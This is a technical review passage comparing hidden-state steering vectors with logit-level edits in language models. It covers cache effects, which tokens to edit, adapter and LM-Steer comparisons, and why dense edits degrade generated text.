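A comparison with banned words supports this reading. Vitenko blocked the words that open doubting paragraphs, at the same positions where the vector would have acted. A ban edits the logits and changes no stored entry, so it can affect later tokens only through the text. On 400 mathematics questions, the ban saved 24.8% of tokens, about three-quarters of the 32.2% that the vector saved.

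Vitenko also checked whether the effect of many edits grows or fades over a long answer. In an earlier test with a closely related vector, the unedited model began 41.8% of its 6th to 10th paragraphs with a sign of doubt, compared with 0.4% for the edited model. For the 31st to 50th paragraphs, the figures were 46.8% and 0.0%. The edited answers became less repetitive as they went on, and their paragraphs stayed about the same length.

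The test covers only sparse editing. According to Vitenko, paragraph breaks make up 3% to 5% of all tokens, but in the cache test they made up closer to 1%. With even attention, the share S_i would also have been about 1%, so we would expect a ratio close to 1 from the formula. An edit at every token could raise S_i to 90% or more, so Vitenko's result doesn't contradict the claim that dense edits accumulate. Neither Vitenko nor Belitsky and colleagues ran the same fixed text with an edit at every token, which would test that claim.

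There are other reasons not to generalise from the median of 1.00. A paragraph break may hold little that later tokens need, whereas an edit to a name or a number could matter much more. The edit could also change the cache in only seven layers. And when the model is almost certain of the next token, as it often is in the middle of a calculation, that token's logit lead over other tokens can shrink by several points with little change in its probability.

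Sparse edits can still break the text. When Vitenko added the vector at twice the length of the hidden state in a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, 39% of the answers reached the token limit. Reversing the vector at its normal strength made the 1.7-billion-parameter model produce expressions of self-doubt far more often, and 55% of its answers reached the limit, up from 0.75% without an edit. The cache test didn't cover these settings, but the text route alone could explain the reversed vector's effect, because each doubt added to the text gives the model more to check.

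### Which tokens to edit

Some methods let the developer choose which tokens to edit. Zhang and colleagues, for example, describe one version of their edit that acts only at fixed positions in the prompt and another that also acts during decoding.

Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, compared positions using grammar, where it is easy to see which word should change. They computed vectors for the past, present and future tenses and added them to the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In one task, the prompt showed two sentences, each followed by an exact repetition, and then gave a third sentence for the model to repeat. For "It is snowing." and the past-tense vector, the results were:

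| Tokens edited | Output |
|---|---|
| All verb tokens in the prompt's sentence | It was snowing. |
| Only the last verb token in the prompt | It is snowing. |
| Only the full stop, or only the prompt's last token | It is snowing. |
| The last token at every generation step | It was a day |
| The generated "It", just before the verb | It was snowing. |
| The generated verb | It is snowing. |

The two routes explain most of this table. The hidden state at the generated "It" produces the logits for the next word, so an edit there can change "is" to "was" directly, and "was" then affects later words through the text route. An edit at the generated verb comes after the model has output "is", so it can't change that word. It could still have changed the next word, "snowing", whose logits come from the hidden state at "is", but it didn't.

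Editing the hidden states at the prompt's verb tokens worked only through the cache, because those tokens are fixed and their hidden states don't produce the logits for any word of the answer. To repeat the sentence, the model has to attend to the verb's cache entries, which the edit had altered. Editing only the last verb token left enough of the original information for the model to copy the present tense. This adds to Vitenko's result by suggesting that even a few edits can have a decisive effect through the cache if they fall on the words that the next step depends on.

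Editing at every generation step changed the tense, but it also removed the subject, the snow, from the sentence. Klerings and colleagues report that late or prolonged edits can change the topic and break the text, and that the best time to edit is just before the verb. The evidence is thin, since they tried only two tenses on three examples for each of two tasks and judged the outputs by reading them. In the other task, converting a sentence to a different tense, none of the edits at prompt tokens worked. They suggest that such edits redirect the model more easily when it is copying a pattern than when the task requires grammatical reasoning.

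A developer also has to know in advance where the verb will appear, which is possible in a test sentence but not in text the model generates freely. For properties such as warmth or honesty, no single word is the obvious place to edit.

Editing the whole prompt may be a much stronger intervention than editing a few of its words. It changes all of the prompt's cached entries in the layers above the edit before the model generates its first word. When the edit applies only to generated tokens, the prompt's cached entries stay unedited and may keep the answer relevant to the request.

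Editing the prompt tokens can break the generated text even without edits during decoding. In their main experiments, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026, *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*) edited every prompt token, using steering vectors for 100 concepts on Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-2-7B-Chat. They raised the strength in 25 equal steps and had another model label each output as normal, related to the concept or corrupted. Stronger edits brought out the concept but also produced corrupted outputs.

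The right strength also varies between setups. Gao and colleagues chose their range of strengths according to the configuration. Klerings and colleagues needed values of 5 to 25 for Llama and 100 to 250 for Qwen2.5-7B, probably because Qwen's hidden states have larger magnitudes.

Klerings and colleagues found edits during generation more effective than edits to the prompt. But their prompt edits covered at most the verb tokens of one sentence, so the rest of the prompt still indicated the original tense. Their result doesn't show how editing the whole prompt would compare.

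## Experiments that compare hidden-state edits with logit edits

Few experiments compare hidden-state edits with logit edits on the same model and task. Papers mostly compare new methods with older ones of the same kind, as *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* does. Sanchez's adapter study, from April 2026, compares the two kinds and makes the strongest claim, that hidden states are "the correct level" at which to correct generated text.

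### What Sanchez did and found

Sanchez notes that chat models often rank a falsehood above a politically sensitive fact even though their hidden states still contain the fact. The test set has 31 such facts. A fact counts as corrected when the true statement becomes more probable than every false alternative supplied with it.

The adapter has about 786,000 parameters and sits after the last layer of a Qwen3 model whose weights stay fixed. Sanchez trained it on 15 of the facts and tested it on the other 16, using five random splits for each of three model sizes (4, 8 and 14 billion parameters). It corrected all 15 training facts. Of the held-out facts, it corrected between 11% and 39% (about two to six facts), depending on the model and the split, compared with about 6.5% (about one fact) without the adapter. The adapter generalises a little but mostly memorises, which is unsurprising with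 more than 50,000 parameters for each training fact. Sanchez also trained it to preserve unrelated knowledge and found no losses there.

These results concern the ranking of supplied sentences. To see what the adapter does to generated text, Sanchez used the 14-billion-parameter instruct model and compared two ways of applying the adapter. A second adapter, with about 19 million parameters, edited the logits instead:

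| Adapter | Applied at all positions | Applied at the current position only |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state adapter | Incoherent text | Coherent, less censored text |
| Logit adapter | Incoherent, repetitive text | Incoherent, repetitive text |

Sanchez also tried ordinary steering vectors in 30 settings. None of the settings corrected any of the five facts used for that test.

Earlier versions of the study found no effect from the adapters. Sanchez traced this to a fault in how the code called MLX, Apple's machine-learning library. The call returned gradients of zero without an error message, so the adapters had learned nothing.

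### Whether hidden states are the correct level

Sanchez's conclusion holds only if the two adapters differ mainly in where they act. But no layer follows the hidden-state adapter, so adding its correction d to the final state has the same effect as adding the bias d W_U to the logits. Adding this bias at each step instead of editing the hidden state would produce the same text, so the coherent text in the table is also an example of a successful logit edit. An adapter placed before the final normalisation would also have an equivalent logit edit.

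The logit adapter has about 25 times as many parameters as the hidden-state adapter, and Sanchez had only a handful of facts to train it on. The sizes suggest that both adapters compress their input to 64 numbers. At that width, a gated adapter for hidden states of 4,096 numbers has 3 × 4,096 × 64 = 786,432 parameters, and a simple adapter for 151,936 logits has 2 × 151,936 × 64, or about 19.4 million. If both adapters have this width, each can produce biases in at most 64 independent directions, and the important difference between them is which directions those are.

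The hidden-state adapter's correction passes through W_U, which the model learned from a large amount of text and which tends to raise or lower the logits of related words together. The logit adapter learns 64 output weights for every token in the vocabulary. Most of those tokens never occur in the training facts, so training does little to constrain their weights. A few bad weights on common words could make a model repeat itself.

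This would be a good reason to write the correction through W_U when training data are scarce. However, the advantage comes from the number of parameters to learn, not the stage at which the edit acts. A logit adapter restricted to biases of the form d W_U would have the same advantage.

The failure of one logit adapter is also weak evidence about logit edits in general. GeDi, DExperts and SWAI change the logits at every generated token and still produce readable text. Trained corrections to the logits do not always fail either. *Logits Are All We Need to Adapt Closed Models*, a 2025 conference paper, adapts models to a task by training a separate model to reweight their next-token probabilities. The method needs access to the logits and a small amount of task data, and the paper reports success on several datasets and models.

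In Sanchez's tests, steering vectors, which also edit hidden states, did worse than either adapter did on its training facts. This suggests that the stage at which an edit is made doesn't by itself determine how well it works. Steering vectors have worked on a different problem, though. *Refusal Steering* (García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus, 2026) used them to control how a larger Qwen3 model refuses questions on politically sensitive topics. Both results can be right, because refusing to answer is a different problem from ranking a falsehood first.

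Finally, Sanchez judged coherence by reading one model's replies to three questions. That is enough to notice when a text has collapsed into repetition, but not enough to establish how often the hidden-state adapter keeps the text coherent, or whether a smaller or weaker logit adapter would also have kept it coherent.

### Why the two modes should have given the same text

The difference within the first row of the table is harder to explain than the difference between the rows. Sanchez suggests that editing all positions damages the stored context, but an edit after the last layer doesn't change the cache.

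Suppose the text so far has ten tokens, and write A(s) for the correction that the adapter computes from a final state s. If the adapter acts at all positions, it changes s_1 to s_10. If it acts only at the current position, it changes s_10. In both cases the logits for the eleventh token are:

z' = (s_10 + A(s_10)) W_U

The other nine changed states could affect only the logits for tokens 2 to 10, which are already part of the text. So with greedy decoding, the two modes should produce identical replies. With sampling, they should assign the same probabilities at each step and differ only by chance. This holds whether the software uses a cache or recomputes the whole text each time. With a cache, the modes are identical after the prompt, since the model processes only one position per step.

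The logit adapter behaved as this argument predicts, because its text was incoherent in both modes. The hidden-state adapter didn't, so something in the experiment must differ from the description. There are several candidates:

- **Placement.** During generation, the adapter may have acted before the last layer, or the software may have passed the changed state back into the stack. In that case it could have altered stored keys and values, and the cache explanation might be right after all.
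- **The number of edited steps.** "Current position only" may have meant the last token of the prompt, with no edits afterwards. The comparison would then be between one edit and an edit at every step. A single edit can decide whether a reply opens with a refusal or an answer, and the unedited model would continue coherently from there.
- **The size of the edit.** Sanchez trained the adapter to overcome very large gaps, such as the margin of −17.56 for the statement about Tiananmen. Corrections of that size could overwhelm ordinary words such as "the" and "of". This would explain why frequent editing ruins the text, but it would explain the difference between the modes only if they also edited different steps.
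- **Mixing between positions.** If the adapter normalised over the whole sequence, for example, its correction at the current position would depend on which other positions it received.
- **Chance.** If Sanchez sampled the replies, three questions leave room for an unlucky set, though a consistent difference between coherent and incoherent text makes this less likely.

An experimenter could separate most of these possible causes by running one fixed text through the model in both modes and comparing the next-token logits at each position where the model would generate a word. If the logits differed where both modes edited the current position, the likely cause would be placement or mixing. If the logits matched, the cause would be the choice of steps or the sampling. Until someone reports such a check, the cause remains unknown, and the result can't be used as evidence that dense editing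 corrupts the cache.

### A final-state edit against a fixed logit bias

Han, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models*, ran a more informative comparison. Their method, LM-Steer, learns a square matrix M that changes every token's unembedding vector from w_v to w_v + εM w_v, where ε sets the strength. The new logit can be written in two ways:

z'_v = s · (w_v + εM w_v) = (s + εsM) · w_v

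The first expression changes the unembedding matrix and the second changes the final hidden state. Both expand to the original logit plus a bias of εsM w_v, so the same edit can be written as a change to the weights, the hidden state or the logits. In their code, Han and colleagues change the hidden state, partly because many models use one table for both input and output vectors, and changing that table would also affect how the model reads the prompt.

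They compared LM-Steer with a "soft blacklist", which learns one fixed bias per token and adds it to the logits in every context. They note that adding a learned fixed vector to the final hidden state has a similar effect. The comparison therefore tests whether the bias should depend on the context, since LM-Steer's bias changes with s and the blacklist's doesn't. The results for GPT-2 Large were:

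| Task and measure | Fixed logit bias | LM-Steer |
|---|---|---|
| Less toxicity: prompts with a toxic continuation | 15.4% | 8.9% |
| Less toxicity: perplexity | 18.3 | 28.3 |
| More positive: positive continuations of neutral prompts | 86.4% | 90.7% |
| More positive: positive continuations of negative prompts | 25.6% | 41.2% |
| More positive: perplexity | 99.5 | 41.2 |
| More negative: positive continuations of positive prompts | 73.7% | 54.8% |
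| More negative: perplexity | 51.0 | 57.7 |

LM-Steer came closer to the target on every task. Its largest advantage was on prompts that pushed the text away from the target, where a context-dependent bias should matter most. Perplexity was lower with LM-Steer on one task and higher on the other two, so the fixed bias was not consistently worse for fluency. LM-Steer also has far more parameters, with about 1.6 million matrix entries for GPT-2 Large compared with about 50,000 biases for the blacklist.

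The lead on toxicity may be less certain than it appears in the table. With the same setting, 19.8% of the prompts that Han and colleagues used to choose the strength still had a toxic continuation. In the main test, the figure was at most 12.9% for all three GPT-2 sizes.

LM-Steer is also relevant to the puzzle in Sanchez's study. Han and colleagues wrapped the function that turns final states into logits, so the edit acts at every generated token. The text stayed fluent at moderate strengths. As they raised the strength from one unit to eight, the share of prompts with a toxic continuation fell from 56.0% to 11.8%, and perplexity rose gradually from 24.2 to 31.3. So editing the final state at every token doesn't always ruin the text, though these continuations had at most 20 tokens and longer ones might have deteriorated.

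The same paper also reports lower toxicity for LM-Steer than for GeDi and DExperts. That comparison is weaker because the figures for the older methods match those Liu and colleagues published two years earlier. Liu and colleagues measured perplexity with GPT-2 XL, while Han and colleagues used GPT-2 Large. The toxicity scores come from Perspective, an online classifier that changes over time. For this reason, *Goodtriever* (2023), another paper on reducing toxicity, rescored the older methods' outputs with a single version of the classifier.

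A small human evaluation avoided the problem of changing software by having four students compare 50 outputs from LM-Steer with outputs from DExperts. They rated LM-Steer less toxic in 24.0% of judgements and DExperts less toxic in 19.5%, with ties in the rest. They rated LM-Steer more fluent in 25.0% and DExperts in 23.0%. The largest difference was in staying on topic, where they preferred LM-Steer in 32.0% of judgements and DExperts in 11.5%.

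### An early hidden-state method against two logit methods

Both methods in that comparison act after the last layer. PPLM, the oldest hidden-state method in these tests, instead uses a classifier's gradients to adjust the model's internal states at each step, before the model predicts the next word from them. Because the model's own computation processes the change, PPLM is a real alternative to logit editing.

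Liu and colleagues tested it against GeDi and DExperts on toxicity, and also on sentiment. For sentiment, they used prompts that lead equally often to positive and negative text, as well as prompts that lead almost always to negative text. With positive text as the target, the results were:

| Method | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity, toxicity test | Positive text from neutral prompts | Positive text from negative prompts | Perplexity, sentiment test |
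|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 52.0% | 25.5 | 50.0% | 0.0% | 29.3 |
| PPLM (hidden states) | 51.8% | 32.6 | 52.7% | 8.7% | 142.1 |
| GeDi (logits) | 21.7% | 60.0 | 86.0% | 26.8% | 58.4 |
| DExperts (logits) | 12.8% | 32.4 | 94.5% | 36.4% | 45.8 |

On toxicity, PPLM and DExperts had almost the same perplexity, so their text was roughly equally fluent, but DExperts removed about three-quarters of the toxic cases and PPLM removed almost none. On sentiment, PPLM made the text much less predictable and had little effect on the sentiment of continuations from neutral prompts. When the target was negative text, PPLM lowered the positive share of these continuations to 39.1%, while DExperts lowered it to 3.8%.

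On 120 prompts, with three people rating each comparison, raters judged DExperts less toxic than PPLM more often than the reverse. The toxicity classifier also scored DExperts as less toxic.

These results show that hidden-state edits don't always work better than logit edits, but not that logit edits are generally better. PPLM gets its signal from a classifier, while the two extra models in DExperts score every possible next word. That richer signal could explain much of DExperts' advantage. PPLM was also so slow that Liu and colleagues tested it on only 1,000 of the 10,000 toxicity prompts. Because PPLM is an early method, its results may not apply to the trained or contrastive vectors that later researchers added at a middle layer.

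### Choosing the edit in logits and writing it into the hidden state

Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, separated the choice of what to change from the place where the change acts. One of their methods uses the logit lens in both directions:

1. Multiply the hidden state by W_U to get a provisional logit for every token.
2. Set the logit of a topic word, such as "coffee", to α times the highest logit.
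3. Turn the edited logits back into a hidden state and let the model continue from it.

W_U has no ordinary inverse, so the third step uses a pseudo-inverse, which reproduces the edited logits only approximately.

The experimenters compared this with the tuned lens, a variant that adds a learned transformation before W_U. They also compared it with three methods that take their directions from data: contrastive steering vectors, linear probes, and sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of features from hidden states. The test used four models with up to 8 billion parameters, ten simple topics and 210 open prompts, such as "What is your favorite dad joke?". An edit succeeded if the topic word appeared in the 30 generated tokens. Llama-3.1-8B judged coherence, including relevance to the prompt, and its ratings correlated well with human ratings.

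The two lens methods generally worked best. The first put the topic into about half of the outputs and the second into about three-fifths, and both kept coherence within one point of the unedited average. The probes and steering vectors needed larger edits, even though the probes classified their training and test examples perfectly. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that these methods often learn accidental features of the example sentences. In the models that could follow instructions, asking the model to mention the topic gave more coherent text than any of the edits.

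At high strength, all the methods made the model's text repetitive. The lens methods made it repeat the topic word, as in "Yoga, Yoga, Yoga", while the other methods made it repeat unrelated words. For example, the text from one steering vector for yoga ended in a long run of "initially". The edits from the sparse autoencoders were also almost at right angles to those from the lenses, even when both succeeded.

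The success of the lens methods suggests that logits can help identify which hidden-state edit to make, at least for concrete words. The test favoured these methods because success depended on a particular word appearing. They were more limited for broader targets: Bhalla and colleagues could steer a model towards religion by choosing about ten words such as "holy", but they had no comparable list for making it write in French.

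The comparison also omits the simplest alternative, adding a bias to the logit of "coffee" without editing the hidden states. A large enough bias would put the word into every output, so the comparison would need to test whether the text stays more coherent when the hidden states are edited and later layers can adapt to the topic.

### How a matched comparison could work

The tests by Ma and colleagues and by Vitenko come closer to answering that question, and the hidden-state edit did better in both. But the logit edits were crude, because one forced the target token and the other banned certain words.

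A result by Taimeskhanov and colleagues points to a better-matched pair. In their simplified model, contexts have fixed vectors and no normalisation precedes the logits. They show that adding a contrastive steering vector to the final state with strength α gives:

z' = z + α(average z over positive examples − average z over negative examples)

This formula resembles the one for DExperts, except that the two sets of logits come from the same model reading stored examples instead of from two other models reading the current text. In a real model, this formula holds for a vector computed and added after the final normalisation. A developer could therefore compute the bias from recorded logits, without access to hidden states.

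An experimenter could derive a logit bias and a middle-layer vector from the same set of contrastive examples and apply each in a separate run. The experimenter would tune the strength of each edit on separate prompts until both achieved the same trait score, then compare coherence. Since both edits would come from the same examples and act at the same tokens, any remaining difference would be much easier to attribute to the layer than the differences in Sanchez's comparison. A further run could apply the middle-layer edit but rebuild the cache from the unedited model after each token. This would separate the benefit of later layers processing the edit for the current word from the effect of changed keys and values on later words.

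## Why editing every token can degrade the text

Both Sanchez and Belitsky et al. suspect that frequent edits ruin a text by damaging the stored context. Frequent edits may also do harm because they give errors more chances to occur, change tokens that needed no change, can push hidden states outside their normal range, and can draw attention away from important words.

### More edits, more chances to fail

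Suppose each edit has a 0.5% chance of derailing the text, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n edits derails it is:

1 − (1 − 0.005)^n

If each edit had an independent 0.5% chance of causing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 63% after 200 edits and 18% after 40. These figures are only an illustration, because the 0.5% is invented and real edits are not independent. An edit rarely matters where the model is nearly certain of the next token, such as in the second half of a long word. The model also recovers from some errors, as when Llama-3.3-70B went off topic and then restarted its answers. Other errors make further errors more likely, because a repeated phrase becomes part of the input and raises the chance that the model will repeat it again.

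The comparison also assumes the edits are equally strong. A developer who edits only 40 tokens may need stronger edits to get the same effect. If the risk per edit rose to 2.5%, 40 edits would derail the text 64% of the time, eliminating the advantage of editing fewer tokens.

Johnson, Huo and Li (2026), in *Temperature-driven inversion and nonlinear dynamics in ChatGPT-like AIs*, studied how repetition develops over a text. They generated texts of up to 300 tokens with Llama-3.1-70B and computed the direction from the average hidden state of the least repetitive texts to that of the most repetitive. How far a text's hidden states lay along this direction predicted how repetitive it was, with a rank correlation of 0.933 on separate texts. The position at each step depended on both of the previous two steps, so the risk at each token depends on what came earlier. The effect was small, as including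 the earlier of the two steps improved predictions by a median of 4.6%.

They also pushed the hidden states in five directions during generation, at several strengths and levels of randomness. The resulting change in repetition had a correlation of only 0.199 with the immediate shift along the measured direction, but 0.842 with the shift at later steps. The size of the immediate shift may therefore be a poor guide to how much an edit damages the text. The second correlation is partly to be expected, because the later hidden states are computed from text whose repetition has already changed.

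### Edits where none is needed

A fixed vector changes the logits at every token where a developer adds it, including tokens that were already right. *Steer Where It Matters* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined this in vision-language models, which take images as well as text. The edit was meant to stop the models from describing objects that aren't in the picture.

Few tokens in an answer depend on the image. When the experimenters removed the image and kept the text fixed, the probability of most tokens hardly changed. For the most affected 5% of tokens, it changed by a factor of at least 10 in LLaVA-1.5-7B and 20 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

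The experimenters then took an answer that the unedited model had written and ran it through the model with two versions of the edit. One added the vector at the same strength at every token. The other used a higher strength at words that human annotations linked to real or invented objects, and a lower strength elsewhere. The constant edit changed the probabilities of many background words, while the targeted edit mainly changed those of the object words.

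This demonstration is useful, but Zhang and colleagues plot it for a fixed answer and give no totals over many answers. The targeted version is designed to edit background words less, so it was bound to disturb them less. A word can also become less probable and still be the model's first choice.

Their results for freely generated answers suggest that the disturbance makes the answers worse. In LLaVA, a constant edit lowered the share of answers with an invented object from 36.4% to 28.1%, but it also lowered the share of real objects mentioned from 50.3% to 44.5%. An edit whose strength varied from token to token lowered the first figure further, to 19.7%, and raised the second slightly above its original level, to 51.8%. Qwen showed the same pattern with smaller losses. The two edits may also have differed in average strength, so better placement may not explain the whole gain.

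The test with a fixed answer is close to the one missing from the research on the cache, because it runs the same text with an edit at every token. However, it also edited each background word directly, so the result doesn't show how much of the change came through stored keys and values. An experimenter could measure that by editing every token up to some point and looking only at the unedited tokens that follow.

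### Hidden states outside their normal range

Adding a vector changes both the direction and the length of a hidden state. A strong edit can produce a state unlike any that the later layers received in training, and they may process it poorly. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) separated the effects of direction and length.

They measure direction by γ, the cosine similarity between the edited state and the steering vector. One way to reach a chosen γ is to add as much of the vector as each token needs. Another is to rotate the state towards the vector. Let r be the state's original length, s the steering direction and v the direction of the part of the state that is at right angles to s, with s and v both scaled to length one. The rotated state is:

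h' = β r (γ s + √(1 − γ²) v)

The number β sets the new length, and β = 1 keeps the old one. Suppose a state has a length of 10, starts at right angles to the steering vector and has to reach a γ of 0.7:

| Edit | Part along the steering vector | Rest of the state | Total length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Rotation, same length | 7.0 | 7.1 | 10 |
| Rotation, 1.2 times the length | 8.4 | 8.6 | 12 |
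| Addition | 9.8 | 10 | 14 |

All three edits give a state with the same direction, and only the length differs.

Aparin and Gaintseva edited the hidden state at every token, at a layer three-quarters of the way through the model, to control truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Simple classifiers recognised these properties about as well from a hidden state's direction alone as from the full state, but did little better than chance from the state's length alone.

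The side effects depended on the length of the edited hidden state. At a γ of 0.7, rotation that kept the original length gave a perplexity about 1.8 times as high as rotation with β = 1.2, while the target measures varied by no more than about 2.5 points. Addition also did less damage than strict rotation at high values of γ. These results complicate the case for rotation in *Spherical Steering* (2026), which reports that rotation preserves the quality of open-ended text. However, that method also adjusts the strength of its edits to the model's uncertainty, which may prevent the most extreme ones.

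Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a strongly rotated state has too little room left for other information. This is hard to reconcile with the normalisation at the start of each block, which removes differences in length, so the next block receives practically the same input from all three edits in the table. Length can still matter because each later block adds its output to the state, and the same output changes the direction of a long state less than that of a short one. If an unusual direction causes those blocks to produce bad outputs, a longer state would limit the damage.

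The evidence on length is not entirely consistent. When the experimenters added the same amount of the vector at every token, restoring the hidden state's original length afterwards made little difference. They computed perplexity on 200 existing passages, so the figures measure how much the edits disturb predictions, not whether the text the models generated made sense.

A single edit can push a hidden state out of its usual range, so unusual hidden states explain the harm from strong edits better than the harm from frequent ones. Editing every token pushes the state out of range at every step, so the model has no unedited step in which to recover.

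### Attention drawn away from important words

An edit can also change which earlier tokens the model attends to. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, worked this out for edits to queries, the vectors that an attention head compares with the stored keys. If the edit adds a vector r_q with strength λ to the query at position i, the score for each earlier position j becomes:

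new score_ij = (q_i · k_j + λ r_q · k_j) / √d

Softmax depends only on differences between scores. The ratio of the attention weights on two positions a and b therefore changes by the factor:

exp(λ r_q · (k_a − k_b) / √d)

This is the same rule as for a logit bias, but applied to earlier positions instead of candidate words. Attention shifts towards tokens whose keys point in the direction of r_q, whether or not those tokens are useful.

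Normally, a few tokens receive most of the models' attention. In contexts of about 250 tokens, Luo and colleagues found that fewer than 30 tokens received 80% of it. If an edit raises the scores of all the other tokens by 1 relative to these, the important tokens' share falls from 80% to 60%. In the experiments, such large losses became more common as the edit got stronger.

To test whether these losses cause the damage, the experimenters changed the steering vector. They couldn't remove every part that affects attention, since an edit to a query has no other way to influence the output, and even a mild version of this removed most of the steering effect. Instead, they found the directions in which the keys of important tokens differ from the keys of the rest, and removed those directions from the vector in the 20% of heads most at risk. The results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were:

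| Edit | Truthfulness (steering target) | Instruction following | Science questions | Common sense | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1 | 26.2 | 66.3 | 70.5 | 75.2 |
| Queries | 66.1 | 11.5 | 34.2 | 38.3 | 22.5 |
| Queries, with harmful directions removed | 65.9 | 25.0 | 65.0 | 65.2 | 66.6 |
| Hidden states (contrastive vector) | 76.8 | 14.5 | 25.0 | 27.5 | 14.0 |

The last four columns are averages over four steering targets. Removing the harmful directions restored most of the lost accuracy and kept almost all of the steering effect. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the experimenters directly changed the suspected cause.

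In one arithmetic problem, the prompt gave the price of a pizza delivery as $15, but a model with edited queries answered that the price was not provided. Editing a query doesn't change the keys and values in its own layer, so the price can still be in that layer's cache while the model fails to attend to it. The edit does change the token's hidden state, and therefore the keys and values that higher layers cache for that token, so failed attention and a damaged cache can occur together.

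The problem got worse in long texts. When the task was to find a fact in 16,000 tokens of other material, the unedited model succeeded 97.8% of the time, the model with edited queries 72.6%, and the model with the corrected vector 88.2%. At 1,000 tokens, all three succeeded at least 99.5% of the time.

Luo and colleagues measured accuracy rather than coherence. They chose strengths that maximised the steering effect, which probably made the damage larger than in normal use. They left edits to the full hidden state for later work. Such edits change queries, keys, values and feed-forward outputs together, so nobody can attribute the losses in the table's last row to attention alone.

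If an edit adds the same vector r_k to the key at every position, each score changes by the same amount, q_i · r_k / √d, which cancels in the softmax and leaves the attention weights unchanged. If the edit covers only the generated tokens, the prompt's scores don't change, so the shift no longer cancels. Suppose the prompt and the answer so far each receive half of the attention. Raising the scores of all the answer's tokens by 1 would lower the prompt's share to 27%, and lowering them by 1 would raise it to 73%. Editing every token of the answer but not the prompt could therefore make a model attend too little to the request.

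This is a calculation, not a measured effect. It assumes that the edit comes after the normalisation and omits the position-dependent rotation that models such as Llama apply to their keys, so the cancellation would be imperfect in practice.

### What the damage looks like

The text usually gets worse in stages. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered the sentiment, topic, readability and toxicity of summaries written by 13 models. Above a strength of about 2, the models began to invent facts that suited the target. At still higher strengths, they repeated words closely associated with the steering vector. Steering towards toxicity damaged the text from a strength of about 1 and often ended in loops of toxic words. The text degraded less in larger models.

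*Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) compared amplifying a trait with suppressing it. The study tested six traits, including malice, sycophancy and humour, in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, adding a contrastive vector at every token of the response. Another model rated how strongly each response showed the trait and how coherent it was, meaning clear, not confused and free of invented facts. Strong enough edits reduced coherence whether they amplified or suppressed the trait. For all six traits in both models, coherence began to fall at a lower edit strength, and fell more steeply, when the edit amplified the trait.

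Unusual hidden states are a better explanation for this difference than the number of edits, which can't explain it because both directions used the same vector at every response token. A chat model rarely writes malicious or extremely passionate text, so amplifying such a trait moves the model further from its normal behaviour than making the text more neutral does.

Izawa and colleagues also found a way to reduce the damage without skipping any tokens. They traced most of each trait's expression to three attention heads in a single layer and edited only those heads' outputs. They compared methods by the average trait score each could reach while keeping coherence at 80 or more out of 100. For humour in Qwen, editing the hidden state after the feed-forward block reached 17.8, while editing the three heads reached 60.7. Editing the heads gave the best result in 20 of 24 combinations of model,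 trait and direction. The exceptions include attempts to amplify harmful traits in Llama, where editing the hidden state after the attention block worked better.

The experimenters attribute the improvement to less noise, because a hidden state contains information from every earlier block, and a vector computed from it may carry some that is unrelated to the trait. The experiment doesn't isolate this explanation, but it does show that what an edit adds matters as well as how often it is applied. The result is also evidence against the cache being the main cause. In Qwen, the heads are in layer 20, where the experimenters had also edited hidden states for most traits. For those traits, both kinds of edit affect the cache in the same number of higher layers, yet the text was more coherent when only the heads were edited.

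*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) compared three hidden-state methods with prompting and fine-tuning on four models, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. One task was to include one of 60 concepts, such as a colour, in texts of up to 100 tokens. When the hidden-state methods succeeded, the texts became less fluent and followed the prompt less closely, partly because they were repetitive. These methods were also much less effective on instruction-tuned models than on base models.

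Prompting and fine-tuning were better at introducing a concept but worse at removing toxicity. Braun and colleagues found that prompting hardly affected the quality of summaries, though it gave weaker control than steering in small models. In larger models the two were about equally effective, so prompting may be the safer choice for many goals. Neither study compared dense and sparse versions of the same edit, so we can't tell from them how much of the lost quality comes from editing every token.

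### Measures that miss the damage

Common benchmarks can fail to detect a complete breakdown in the text. Izawa and colleagues tracked scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, as they increased the strength of the edit. For every trait except the tendency to invent facts, scores stayed within 0.5% of the original, even at strengths where the text had become incoherent. Scores on a test of instruction following dropped slightly, but only after coherence had collapsed.

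The format of the test probably accounts for much of this. The edit acted only on response tokens, and a multiple-choice answer can be a single letter. If the experimenters applied the edit the same way on MMLU, it affected very few steps before the model answered. In a reply of several hundred tokens, the same edit has far more chances to do harm. Benchmarks can detect damage when an edit is strong and covers every layer, as shown by the large losses Luo and colleagues measured on science questions.

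Perplexity has a different weakness. In Qwen, Izawa and colleagues found that it rose by a similar amount whether they amplified or suppressed a trait, although coherence fell much faster with amplification. Macocco and colleagues found that repetition and sentence length distort it. The name also covers several different measurements:

- Izawa and colleagues gave the generated text to the unedited version of the same model.
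- Macocco and colleagues gave the generated text to a separate model, OLMo2-13B.
- Aparin and Gaintseva measured how well the edited model predicted existing passages.

The first two measures use text that the edited model wrote, and both can give repetitive text a good score. The third doesn't use the edited model's own text, so repetition can't mask a disturbance, but it also can't show whether the model would start repeating itself.

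Macocco and colleagues recommend the type-token ratio, which is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. The word "yoga" written 20 times has a ratio of 0.05. This ratio tracked judgments of fluency more closely than perplexity did. It normally falls as a text gets longer, so it is useful only for comparing texts of similar length, and it doesn't identify a fluent text that contradicts itself or changes the subject.

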